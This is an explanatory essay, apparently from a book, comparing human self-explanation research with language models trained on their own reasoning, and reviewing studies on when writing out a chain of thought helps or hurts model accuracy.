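Nobody checks the reasoning, so the method relies on the assumption that reasoning is better, on average, when it ends in the right answer. Training can also stall, because the model never trains on problems it keeps getting wrong. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they call rationalisation, in which they told the model the right answer to each question it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed this hint and trained the model as if it had found the reasoning unaided.

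They also tested the method on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems:

| How they trained GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No training, only sample problems with reasoning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| On the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| On its own successful reasoning | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| On its own successful reasoning, with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The test questions were new, so the training had a lasting effect. But the models trained on reasoning, unlike the model trained on answers, also wrote reasoning during the test, so the table can't show how much of their advantage came from what they had learned and how much from reasoning through each question.

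### Explaining an answer supplied by someone else

Rationalisation resembles explaining a worked example, since both start from something known to be right. But a worked example includes the steps of the solution, and the model is given only the final answer. Rationalisation is closer to Siegler's experiment, in which five-year-olds who explained the correct answer improved more than those who explained their own answers.

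Rationalisation raised GPT-J's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and by 0.6 on GSM8K, which is about 8 of the 1,319 test problems. On GSM8K, it added only 0.5 percent of the training problems to the data, so the model could rarely produce reasoning that led to the correct answer even when given that answer. Rationalisation helped more with addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent after one round of training. Without rationalisation, the model mostly had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

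*ExPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model on explanations it writes after seeing the correct answer, and calls these self-explanations. On hard mathematics problems, they often contain more correct steps than the model's unaided attempts, in wording close to what it would normally use. The model can therefore learn from problems where all its unaided attempts fail. The familiar wording matters if, as *ExPO* suggests, reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what a model already does and adds little new knowledge.

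The physics student who explained a minus sign could form a rule while explaining it. A model's weights change only afterwards, when training on its explanation makes it more likely to write similar ones.

### Learning to predict explanations

To test whether explaining teaches a network anything beyond how to explain, researchers can make sure the network can't use its explanations. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) did this in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* with agents, here neural networks that move around a simulated room and learn from rewards. Each room held four objects, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. One object might be the only green one, for example, while the shapes and textures came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all four.

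During training, the simulation produced sentences about the object in front of the agent and about why a choice was right or wrong. Some agents had to predict these sentences as an extra output. In the test, these agents chose correctly 91.3 percent of the time in a two-dimensional room, compared with 61.9 percent for agents trained without explanations. In a three-dimensional room, the figures were 92.7 and 29.5 percent, where guessing would give about 25. The agents received no explanations in the test, and their predicted sentences didn't feed into their choices, so the benefit must have been in the weights.

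In the two-dimensional room, agents trained without explanations learned to find an object in an odd position and partly learned to use colour, but made little progress with shape or texture. Agents that predicted explanations learned to use all four properties. Predicting sentences unrelated to the room didn't help, so an extra prediction task was not enough by itself.

Explanations could also determine which rule an agent learned. In another experiment, the right object stood out in colour, shape and texture during training, so agents could find it using any of the three. In the test, a different object stood out in each feature. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55 percent of the time and by texture 15 percent. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only texture chose by texture 86 percent of the time. Meaningful labels similarly led students who explained the robots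 to notice the feet.

Agents that received the explanations as input, without having to predict them, did no better than agents with none. This resembles the human finding that producing an explanation is better than receiving one, but the agents began with no knowledge of language, whereas a student given an explanation can at least read it. The simulation also supplied the explanations, which were always correct, so the experiments show that a network can learn from producing explanations, but not that it can learn from ones it devised itself.

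### Rewarding only the answer

Today's reasoning models learn from a great many explanations of their own, through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program compared the final answers with the known one, or ran tests if the answer was computer code. It then scored each response against the others in its group:

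advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

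R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but none for the quality of the reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, summarizes the principle as "check the destination, skip the path". The method suits tasks where people can check an answer but can't easily demonstrate a good way to reach it. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its chains of thought grew much longer and it revisited its own steps more often, although it wasn't directly rewarded for either.

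This is more like practising with an answer key than explaining a textbook to oneself, because the model receives feedback on which of its attempts worked but not on why.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A lucky guess after muddled reasoning earns the same reward as a sound solution. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, random guessing is right a fifth of the time. Some of GPT-J's responses with correct answers named a property the answer must have, asserted that one option had it, and concluded that this option was correct. Zelikman and colleagues tried making the model's responses more varied to collect more correct answers. This also collected more bad reasoning and produced worse models, and on addition problems the written working became meaningless.

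Newer models also commonly reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) reports that 20 to 40 percent of correct responses from various models contained flawed reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Such responses seemed to help early in training, when a model could solve few problems properly, but rewarding them later could entrench unreliable reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that training still favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does and that each group of responses is large enough. Suppose a model writes 100 responses, half of them with sound reasoning, and 45 of the sound ones and 15 of the unsound ones end in the right answer. The average reward is 0.6,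 but sound responses average 0.9 and unsound ones 0.3, so training makes sound reasoning more likely overall. However, a quarter of the right answers came from unsound reasoning, and training reinforces each of those 15 responses as much as each of the other 45.

The proof compares only averages, so a particular bad habit could still spread. If a shortcut gives the right answer on 95 percent of the training questions, training will favor it over sound reasoning that gives the right answer on 90 percent.

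Wen and colleagues compared a model with 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They used another model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its judgements by hand. After training, the model was more likely to produce at least one response with both sound reasoning and the right answer, whether it had one attempt or 1,024. This is evidence against the view that such training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

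Rewarding the steps as well may improve the reasoning further. In experiments with small models, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found the highest share of valid reasoning when 90 percent of the reward depended on the steps and 10 percent on the answer. Even then, the validity score was only 0.60 out of 1. This approach also requires a person or program that can identify the right steps.

People who explain their own wrong answers run a similar risk, but they are easier to correct because someone can give them the right explanation afterwards, as Needham and Begg did. Reinforcement learning on answers alone doesn't provide that explanation.

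### Writing thoughts about a text

Students in self-explanation experiments often just have a text to understand, with no question to answer. In 2025, several groups tried something similar with models by adding written thoughts to the training texts.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, argue that published text leaves out most of the thinking behind it. They took a model with 1.1 billion weights and a collection of mathematical web pages. Before each passage of about eight sentences, they inserted the missing background and reasoning, which they had GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, write. They then trained copies of the small model on different versions of the material, each for 8 billion tokens in total, and tested them on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

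| Training material | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated about 16 times | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages, with no repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the original pages | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original pages with inserted thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The 1994 experiment on blood circulation also used rereading as its control, but these controls are stricter. The amount of training was the same, and the inserted thoughts helped more than new real text did.

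All the models wrote out their reasoning during the test. When Ruan and colleagues had the last one reason in ordinary text instead of the special format for thoughts, its score on MATH fell from 25.4 to 20.3 percent, so some of its gain came from practice with that format. Its score was still well above the 5.7 percent of the model that had reread the pages.

On a larger scale, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, trained two models from scratch, each with 8 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of text apiece. For one of them, another model had added thoughts after each document. The prompt for these thoughts recommended the Feynman technique, which means explaining something in simple terms to check that one understands it. The model trained with the added thoughts was trained on only about a third as many documents, but scored 50.1 percent on GSM8K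 compared with 19.2 for the other, and 21.8 percent on MATH compared with 9.1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 75.0 percent compared with 66.5. BoolQ was the only one of the five tests that did not call for a chain of thought, so this is some evidence that the model had learned more than how to reason in writing.

In both studies a different model wrote the thoughts, so the learner may have been picking up that model's knowledge. This may not be the whole explanation, because the learner did better on most tests when Wang and colleagues used a thought-writer with 1.5 billion weights instead of 7 billion. Perhaps the smaller model's thoughts were easier to learn from. But even the smaller model may have had knowledge that the learner lacked.

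Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from thoughts it had written itself. They first trained the small model on some pages with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts so that it knew what to do. It then wrote four candidate thoughts for each new passage, and a program chose one at random, with better odds for candidates with higher weights:

weight = P(thought and passage) / P(thought, given the passage)

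Both probabilities come from the model. A thought scores well if it is plausible in advance and makes the passage easier to predict. It loses points if it is merely the obvious thing to write after reading the passage. In the physics example, "the string pulls to the left" would score well because it makes the minus sign easier to predict.

The researchers trained a new copy of the original model on the passages and chosen thoughts, had that copy write better thoughts, and repeated the process. Accuracy on MATH improved for three rounds and stayed above that of models given the same pages, or the same amount of training, without thoughts. Of these experiments, this is the closest counterpart to self-explanation, because the model explained a text without being given the answers and learned more than it did by rereading. However, GPT-4o-mini helped at the start, and the model's GSM8K scores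 fell each round unless it had extra training on such problems.

Two other results support this conclusion. *RLP* (2025) rewards a model during its early training for thoughts that help it predict the text, and reports gains over models given the same amount of computation. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) starts from the finding that models often draw more conclusions from facts in their prompt than from facts they were trained on. Having a model write out those conclusions and adding them to the training data improved its performance on questions that went beyond the stated facts. Similarly, Lombrozo's driver, who knew the parking rule and the day of the week but hadn't put them together, would benefit from drawing the conclusion in advance.

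### When the written steps are no longer needed

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares models that first write out every step and then learn to do without them to drivers, who may recite each step of changing gear as learners but later do it without thinking. The researchers trained small transformers to follow a counter through up to 25 changes. At first the training data showed the counter's value after every change. The researchers then removed these intermediate values one at a time, until a model had to give the final value directly.

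This often worked in models with only four layers. Four layers can't carry out 25 steps in sequence, so those models must have learned a different method that does much of the computation in parallel. However, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input fell as more steps disappeared. Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that this kind of training can teach a simplified transformer to tell whether a hidden selection of digits contains an even or odd number of 1s, a task that is computationally hard to learn from answers alone. The models clearly retained something from the written steps after those steps were gone, although the steps came from the researchers and not from the models.

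*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in larger models that wrote their own reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the models on programming questions, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The chains of thought grew longer as accuracy rose, then became shorter while accuracy held steady. After training, the models did about as well with their reasoning switched off. The researchers compare this to a popular account of human skill learning, in which people go from not knowing they are bad at something, through deliberate effort, to doing it well without thinking.

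This comparison calls for caution. Models often write out some working even with their reasoning mode switched off, so the test may not have removed all of it. The share of correct reasoning fell as accuracy rose, but that isn't necessarily evidence of bad habits spreading, because Singh and colleagues counted reasoning with skipped steps as incorrect. Shorter chains would therefore score worse even if nothing in them was false. The models also got worse at the tasks they weren't training on once their reasoning began to shrink, whereas people who learn one skill don't usually get worse at unrelated ones.

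The study also had no group that trained without reasoning, so it can't show that the reasoning helped the models learn. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks. It measured how much the reasoning mattered by cutting it off at each token and checking whether the model already favoured its final answer. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training than before, and on 18 it hardly mattered by the end. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little and was too vague for another model to work out the answer, training without reasoning improved accuracy at least about as much as training with it.

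The model could learn those tasks without the reasoning, by practising the answers, just as some children gained nearly as much from extra practice problems as from explaining. Reasoning reliably became more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by over 50 points. A short chain of reasoning at the end of training can therefore mean either that the model has absorbed the steps or that it never needed them. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with direct training.

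### A fair comparison with students

Models asked to answer without reasoning face a stricter test than students do. Students can silently explain things to themselves during the final test, so the self-explanation effect may also come partly from their having become better at explaining. The programming students Pirolli and Bielaczyc's team trained in explanation strategies probably used those strategies on later problems too. By the standard researchers apply to people, a model that does better on new problems while reasoning freely has learned something.

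Experiments on models can be better controlled than experiments on people, because researchers can give identical copies of a model the same text and the same amount of training. But the model experiments provide weaker evidence about whether it helps for learners to produce the explanations themselves. Experiments on people have compared explaining with receiving an explanation, while none of these model studies cleanly compares a model's own thoughts with equally good ones from another source. The larger gains in models came from thoughts that another model wrote.

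People forget gradually, whereas a model keeps what it has learned unless later training overwrites it. The gains in *RLP* survived a further round of training on reasoning, and so did those of Wang and colleagues. After both of their 8-billion-weight models had trained on the same 350,000 worked solutions, the one first trained on text with added thoughts scored 82.4 percent on a set of 500 MATH problems, and the other scored 33.8 percent.

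## Does writing out reasoning hurt models where it hurts people?

A chain of thought helps models most on mathematics and symbolic tasks, but it makes their answers worse on some others. Explaining and describing also make people worse at certain tasks. If these are the same tasks, psychology experiments could help developers find the weaknesses of reasoning models. Liu, Geng, Lombrozo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* by giving models six tasks from those experiments.

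### When should a human weakness carry over?

Liu and colleagues expected reasoning to hurt a model on a task if thinking in words makes people worse at it and the model shares the human limitation that causes this, so they didn't expect every human weakness to carry over.

Liu and colleagues expected models to share the human limitations that come from language. Words are bad at capturing small visual differences, and they suit simple, broad patterns better than complicated grammars or arbitrary exceptions. Writing out reasoning should therefore hurt models when they judge strings from an artificial grammar, recognise faces, or sort vehicles by a pattern with exceptions. The other three tasks were spotting a logical inconsistency, tilting glasses of water and choosing an apartment. The researchers thought the human results on these depended, respectively, on people's lack of training in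 logic, their ability to imagine movement and their small working memory, and models differ from people in all three respects. The paper mixes these expectations with explanations of the results, so it's hard to tell how firmly the researchers held them beforehand.

They tested models from 2024 and earlier, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. For direct answers, they asked for only the answer and stopped the model after ten tokens. This left little room for the unrequested reasoning that Ariel and colleagues found in other comparisons. GPT-4o took part in all six tasks:

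| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognising faces | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Sorting vehicles with exceptions | 2.9 rounds to learn | 12.5 rounds to learn |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency (three sets) | 51–53% | 74–94% |
| Tilting glasses | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing an apartment (three levels of difficulty) | 47–80% | 45–87% |

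GPT-4o lost accuracy, or learned more slowly, on exactly the three tasks where the rule predicts it. But similar results can have different causes, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that people and models work in the same way. If the cause is the same, changes to a task that shrink or enlarge the effect in people should also shrink or enlarge it in the model.

### Strings that follow hidden rules

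Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars similar to the one Fallshore and Schooler had used with students. For each grammar, they gave a model 15 legal strings and then had it judge 44 new ones, one at a time. Half of the new strings were legal strings made illegal by changing one letter, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
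| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

The paper's most striking result, a drop of 36.3 percentage points in accuracy, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off, got 57.7 percent of 440 questions right, while GPT-4o got 94.0 percent when it answered directly. Other differences between the models could explain some of that gap, but reasoning probably explains most of it, because GPT-4o's own accuracy fell from 94.0 to 62.5 percent with a chain of thought in another test on 440 questions.

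The students in the human experiment had memorised their strings and had to describe the rules from memory. GPT-4o had all 15 strings in front of it and still made false claims about them. In one example, it wrote that every string had seven letters and rejected DGBDQC for having six, although the samples had five, six or seven. The string is legal, and checking neighbouring letters would have worked better, because the pairs DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC all appear in the samples.

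Students who described the rules may also have made up false ones, so inventing rules could be a cause of error that people and models share. But GPT-4o's mistake was partly in counting letters, which is hard for models because a token can contain several. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, found that models answering without reasoning correctly counted the letters in 97.7 percent of single-token English words, but in only 46.2 percent of those with six or more tokens. They also found that reasoning can hurt on a spelling task with no obvious human counterpart. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes with 95.2 percent accuracy with reasoning off and 88.6 percent with it on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way.

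When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for pairs of neighbouring letters while reasoning, its accuracy rose only to 68.4 percent. The model seems to have had trouble carrying out this better method in writing, so choosing a bad method can't be the whole problem.

Beyond strings of letters, *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that chains of thought also made models worse at inferring a pattern from pairs of inputs and outputs. Even reasoning models that wrote 40 times as much text did no better than ordinary models answering directly. The paper attributes this to models being better at picking up such patterns than at stating them, which is similar to what Reber found in people.

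### Does reasoning weaken statistical associations?

If people and models both learn regularities that they can't state, reasoning might hurt by interfering with that knowledge. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested one consequence of this idea. Models learn from text which words tend to occur together, and some of these associations reflect stereotypes. If reasoning interferes with statistical knowledge in general, it should weaken all of these associations.

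In one of their tests, a model had to put a man's or a woman's name next to each word in a list about careers and families. The score was

bias = share of career words given the man's name + share of family words given the woman's name − 1

A score of 1 means that every choice fitted the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. The researchers ran 15 such tests, covering race, gender, religion and health, 50 times for each model and condition. These are the average scores:

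| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, but the Claude result compares one model with reasoning on and off. So far, the results fit the idea that writing out reasoning hurts at least some models where it hurts people.

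The second experiment used words such as "cause" and "restore". Both are neutral in themselves, but people usually write about causing bad things, such as damage, and restoring good ones, such as peace. Without reasoning, the models tended to match words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not reliably change this in any model, though the scores for GPT and Claude rose slightly.

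This counts against the idea that reasoning weakens statistical knowledge in general. Apsel and Jones suggest instead that reasoning makes a model's answers reflect the values its developers trained into it. Those values cover stereotypes about women's careers but not the word "restore", and they may differ between developers. The researchers couldn't inspect the models to check this explanation. Their study is also only an indirect test of the grammar result, because the models learned these associations in training, whereas the grammar's regularities were in the prompt.

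### Describing a face that is still in view

Liu and colleagues generated 500 problems for the face task. In each, a model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person in one of five other pictures. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description, including age, hair and eye colour, so the model couldn't use those details to tell them apart.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
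|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

All six models did worse with a chain of thought, though the drop for InternVL2 Llama3 76B could easily be due to chance. The two InternVL2 models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, because weaker models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

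In the human experiments, people described a robber they could no longer see. The models had the first face and the candidates in view the whole time, so their drop in accuracy can't come from a description interfering with a fading memory. Something like the other main explanation could still apply to them, which is that describing a face makes people look at separate features instead of the whole. In one wrong answer, GPT-4o matched two different people by their ears and hairstyle.

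If writing out reasoning hurts because words can't capture the differences between similar faces, it should hurt less when the faces are easy to tell apart in words. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 problems in which the candidate faces had different descriptions. Its accuracy fell from 61 percent when it answered directly to 32 percent when it wrote out its reasoning, a larger drop than on the original problems. This is hard to reconcile with verbal overshadowing, although GPT-4o's direct answers were no better than on the original problems, so the change may not have made the task easier for it.

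### When the answer follows the words

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, examined why describing a picture can hurt accuracy on questions about position, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Of eight open-weight models, six lost between 1.4 and 9.2 percentage points of accuracy when they reasoned before answering, and one gained 2.5. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, in a separate message, kept accuracy within 2.3 points of direct answering. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered less than a point. So the harm came from what the models wrote, not from the length of the text or from losing track of the picture.

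Zhang then tested whether a picture still affected a model's answer after the model had written about it, using 151 photographs in which one thing was to the left or right of another. Zhang kept a model's reasoning about a photograph, removed the concluding sentence, and replaced the photograph with its mirror image, which reversed the correct answer. On a scale from 0, where the picture has no effect on the answer, to 100, where the answer always changes with the picture, seven models averaged 69.6 when answering directly and 3.4 when their earlier reasoning was in place. In 125 cases, the reasoning was already wrong about the original photograph, and the model never corrected the error from the picture.

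The models answered 3,014 questions about overlapping shapes correctly when they answered directly but incorrectly when they reasoned first. In 57 percent of these cases, the chain of thought ended in a false statement about position. In another 24 percent, the stated position was correct but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong. Zhang examined three of the models internally and could still read the true order of the shapes from the network's activity, with about 90 percent accuracy, at the point where the model wrote about them.

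This resembles the original explanation of verbal overshadowing, that the description interferes with the person's memory of what they saw. But the parallel is limited, because describing a car made people worse at recognising a face, while unrelated text barely affected the models. Writing also weakened a tendency to treat whatever is lower in the picture as closer, which improved some models' accuracy when that clue was misleading.

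Some knowledge in models does seem hard to put into words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes models that learned to draw portraits of fictional people from their names. They drew the right eye colour, hair and accessories, but did little better than guessing when asked to describe the same people in words. But most questions about pictures don't need that kind of knowledge. In *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026), four models first described pictures without knowing the question, then answered from their descriptions alone. On average, they scored only 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points lower than when they answered from the pictures.

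### Vehicles with exceptions

The vehicle task was based on the experiment by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder in which explaining made people persist with an unreliable climate pattern. Liu and colleagues made 240 lists of ten vehicles. A feature such as "drives in jungles" pointed to the right class for eight of the ten, and a licence plate replaced the unique colour. The model classified the vehicles one by one and was told after each guess whether it was right. It repeated the list until it made no mistakes in a round or had completed 15 rounds.

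With a chain of thought, GPT-4o needed 12.5 rounds on average instead of 2.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 6.4 instead of 2.3, and Claude 3 Opus needed 5.5 instead of 2.4. GPT-4o still got only about eight vehicles right in the last round, the number it would get by sorting them by climate. Reasoning had helped it in the first round, when every vehicle was new and the climate was a useful clue.

This closely resembles the human result, but the researchers changed the experiment in ways that matter. People explained each vehicle after seeing its correct type, whereas the models reasoned before guessing. The models' task was therefore more like that of Siegler's children who explained their own answers, which didn't help them, than that of those who explained the correct ones. The human control group also talked, but the models in the direct condition wrote almost nothing, so we can't tell whether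 explaining or just writing at length did the harm.

The labels also changed, from the made-up names Dax and Kez to Class A and Class B. In one chain of thought, GPT-4o associated Class A with heavy commercial vehicles and tried to judge whether the vehicle was one. Knowledge about real vehicles didn't help here, and a model that answered immediately had less opportunity to use it.

The models also had less to remember, because every earlier vehicle and its correct class stayed in the prompt. After the first round, they only had to look up the licence plate. Liu and colleagues tried telling GPT-4o to do this:

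| Added instruction | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the licence plate and ignore other features | Learned in all 30 runs, in 4.2 rounds on average | Learned in 11 of 30 runs, 10.5 rounds on average |
| Check whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate | Learned in all 15 runs, in 2.2 rounds on average | Learned in 14 of 15 runs, 3.6 rounds on average |
| Both | Learned in all 15 runs, in 2 rounds | Learned in all 15 runs, in 2 rounds |

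The disadvantage disappeared when GPT-4o received both instructions. The model could therefore use the plates while reasoning, but it usually didn't unless told to. People given the same advice would still have had to memorise ten colours.

Another variation gives a better reason to doubt that the cause is the same in models as in people. Liu and colleagues replaced the individual plates with two plate types, so that type 0 always meant Class A and type 1 always meant Class B. The task now had a simple rule without exceptions, as did the tasks with robots' feet and imaginary creatures' snouts, where explaining helped people. GPT-4o learned the classes in 1.84 rounds on average when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it failed to learn them within seven rounds in 29 of 30 runs. People who explain seem to keep looking for a pattern that covers every case, whereas GPT-4o stuck with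 a poor pattern when a perfect one was available.

### The three tasks with mixed results

In the logic task, the models judged whether two statements could both be true. One had the form "if A, then it is always the case that B". The other was either "A, but not B", which contradicts it, or just "not B", which doesn't. Liu and colleagues made 3,216 such questions from three sources. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 40 percentage points on questions from two of the sources, and Llama 3.1 70B gained on all three. But Claude 3 Opus lost between 3 and 8 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 5 on two of the three. These two models had been among the best when answering directly.

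People in the original experiment became worse at spotting a contradiction after explaining it, probably because they started to read "always" as "usually". One of the prompts for models also asked them to explain why the second statement could be true, and the results were much the same as with a general request to reason. However, the models were asked whether both statements could be true "as explicitly stated", which discourages a loose reading.

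Reasoning may also push models towards literal readings on its own. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "some students passed". Listeners usually take this to mean that not all did, although it is literally true even if all did. Reasoning made 30 of 40 open-weight models less likely to accept the everyday reading of "some" or "or". Qwen3-32B's acceptance of the everyday reading of "some" fell by 51 percentage points. GPT-5 shifted in the same direction, while DeepSeek-V4 shifted the other way. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at different points to ask for an answer, models often gave the everyday reading early on and the literal one by the end.

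Explaining makes people more willing to allow exceptions, but here reasoning seems to have nearly the opposite effect on most models. That could be part of why reasoning helped some models spot contradictions, though the two studies used different models and questions. Neither reading of "some" is simply wrong, and reasoning often improved the same models' understanding of remarks whose meaning depends on context.

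On the tilted glasses questions, reasoning made no reliable difference to any of the five models tested. Their accuracy was between 31 and 42 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four options. With only 100 questions, the test could have missed a moderate loss, and three models' scores did fall by 4 to 8 points. The human experiment also didn't directly test whether using words hurts performance.

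In the apartment task, each model read 80 facts about each of four apartments, along with how much the tenant cared about each fact. Reasoning improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices by 10 to 14 percentage points. It improved GPT-4o's by 7 points on the easiest sets and not at all on the others. The task was mostly adding up scores, which written steps help with. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning hurts people on this task but not models, because models have all the facts in the prompt. But the effect in people is doubtful, so the task may not show which human weaknesses carry over to models.

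### Does the rule find more losses than chance?

Sprague and colleagues had made 378 comparisons between direct answers and chains of thought on standard tests. To compare their results with these, Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons, the number in their own study. No sample had as large an average loss from chain of thought as their study did, and only 11 had at least as many comparisons in which chain of thought did worse.

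This is good evidence that reasoning works unusually badly on the six tasks as a group, but weaker evidence for the rule. The 50 comparisons come from only six tasks, so they aren't independent, and they include the tasks where the rule predicts no loss. Three of the comparisons are Llama 3.1 70B's results on the apartment task, where the model often failed to give an answer after reasoning. Those three losses add up to 98 percentage points, more than the total for the nine grammar comparisons. A better test of the rule would compare many tasks where reasoning hurts people with similar tasks where it doesn't.

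### Abandoning a right answer

Reasoning can also hurt on tasks where people would normally benefit from thinking longer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut models' chains of thought off after each step and made the models answer at that point. They call it harmful overthinking when a model gives the right answer at some point but the wrong one at the end. They tested two language models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition:

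| Test and model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at the first right answer | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen3 | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| GPQA, InternS1 | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| AIME, Qwen3 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| AIME, InternS1 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

These models did much better with full reasoning than with none. They could in principle have done even better by stopping at the right moment, but identifying that moment requires knowing the correct answer.

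The last column also includes lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options ten times would be right at least once 94 percent of the time, but its final answer would still be wrong 75 percent of the time. Guessing can't explain much of the result on the AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but that competition has only 30 problems a year. In similar tests with pictures, the rate was 24 percent when models had to produce an answer and 11 percent when they chose from options. We would expect the opposite if guesses explained most of it.

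Some models changed a correct answer to a wrong one while writing out their reasoning. One correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then misread one side of the picture and changed its answer to five. Another was asked which animal would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It correctly answered krill, then switched to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase. Across 4,842 such cases, most errors came from misreading the picture or from faulty logic, and few came from arithmetic.

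Shorter reasoning may not solve the problem. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped models once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1 to 18.4 percent and accuracy fell slightly. Stopping early probably kept some models from correcting a wrong answer.

Part of the cause may be specific to models. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simplified model that learns from examples of step-by-step reasoning of limited length. If the model has to continue beyond that length, its errors can build up, or later steps can magnify earlier errors. With short prompts, training on more reasoning could at first make this worse. People may also go wrong in a long argument, but the experiments on explaining did not record how often someone abandoned a right answer while explaining.

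### Do newer models have the same weaknesses?

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the six tasks on models from 2026. The closest evidence is Zhang's, which suggests that the weakness with pictures isn't permanent. Reasoning didn't hurt any of the six leading commercial models in that study. When Zhang replaced a picture so that it contradicted what the model had written, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture. Three others, tested with their built-in reasoning off, followed their own text, as the open-weight models had. Greater size alone didn't help, since an open-weight model with 32 billion weights behaved like the smaller ones. But Zhang trained one small model to check the picture again before answering.

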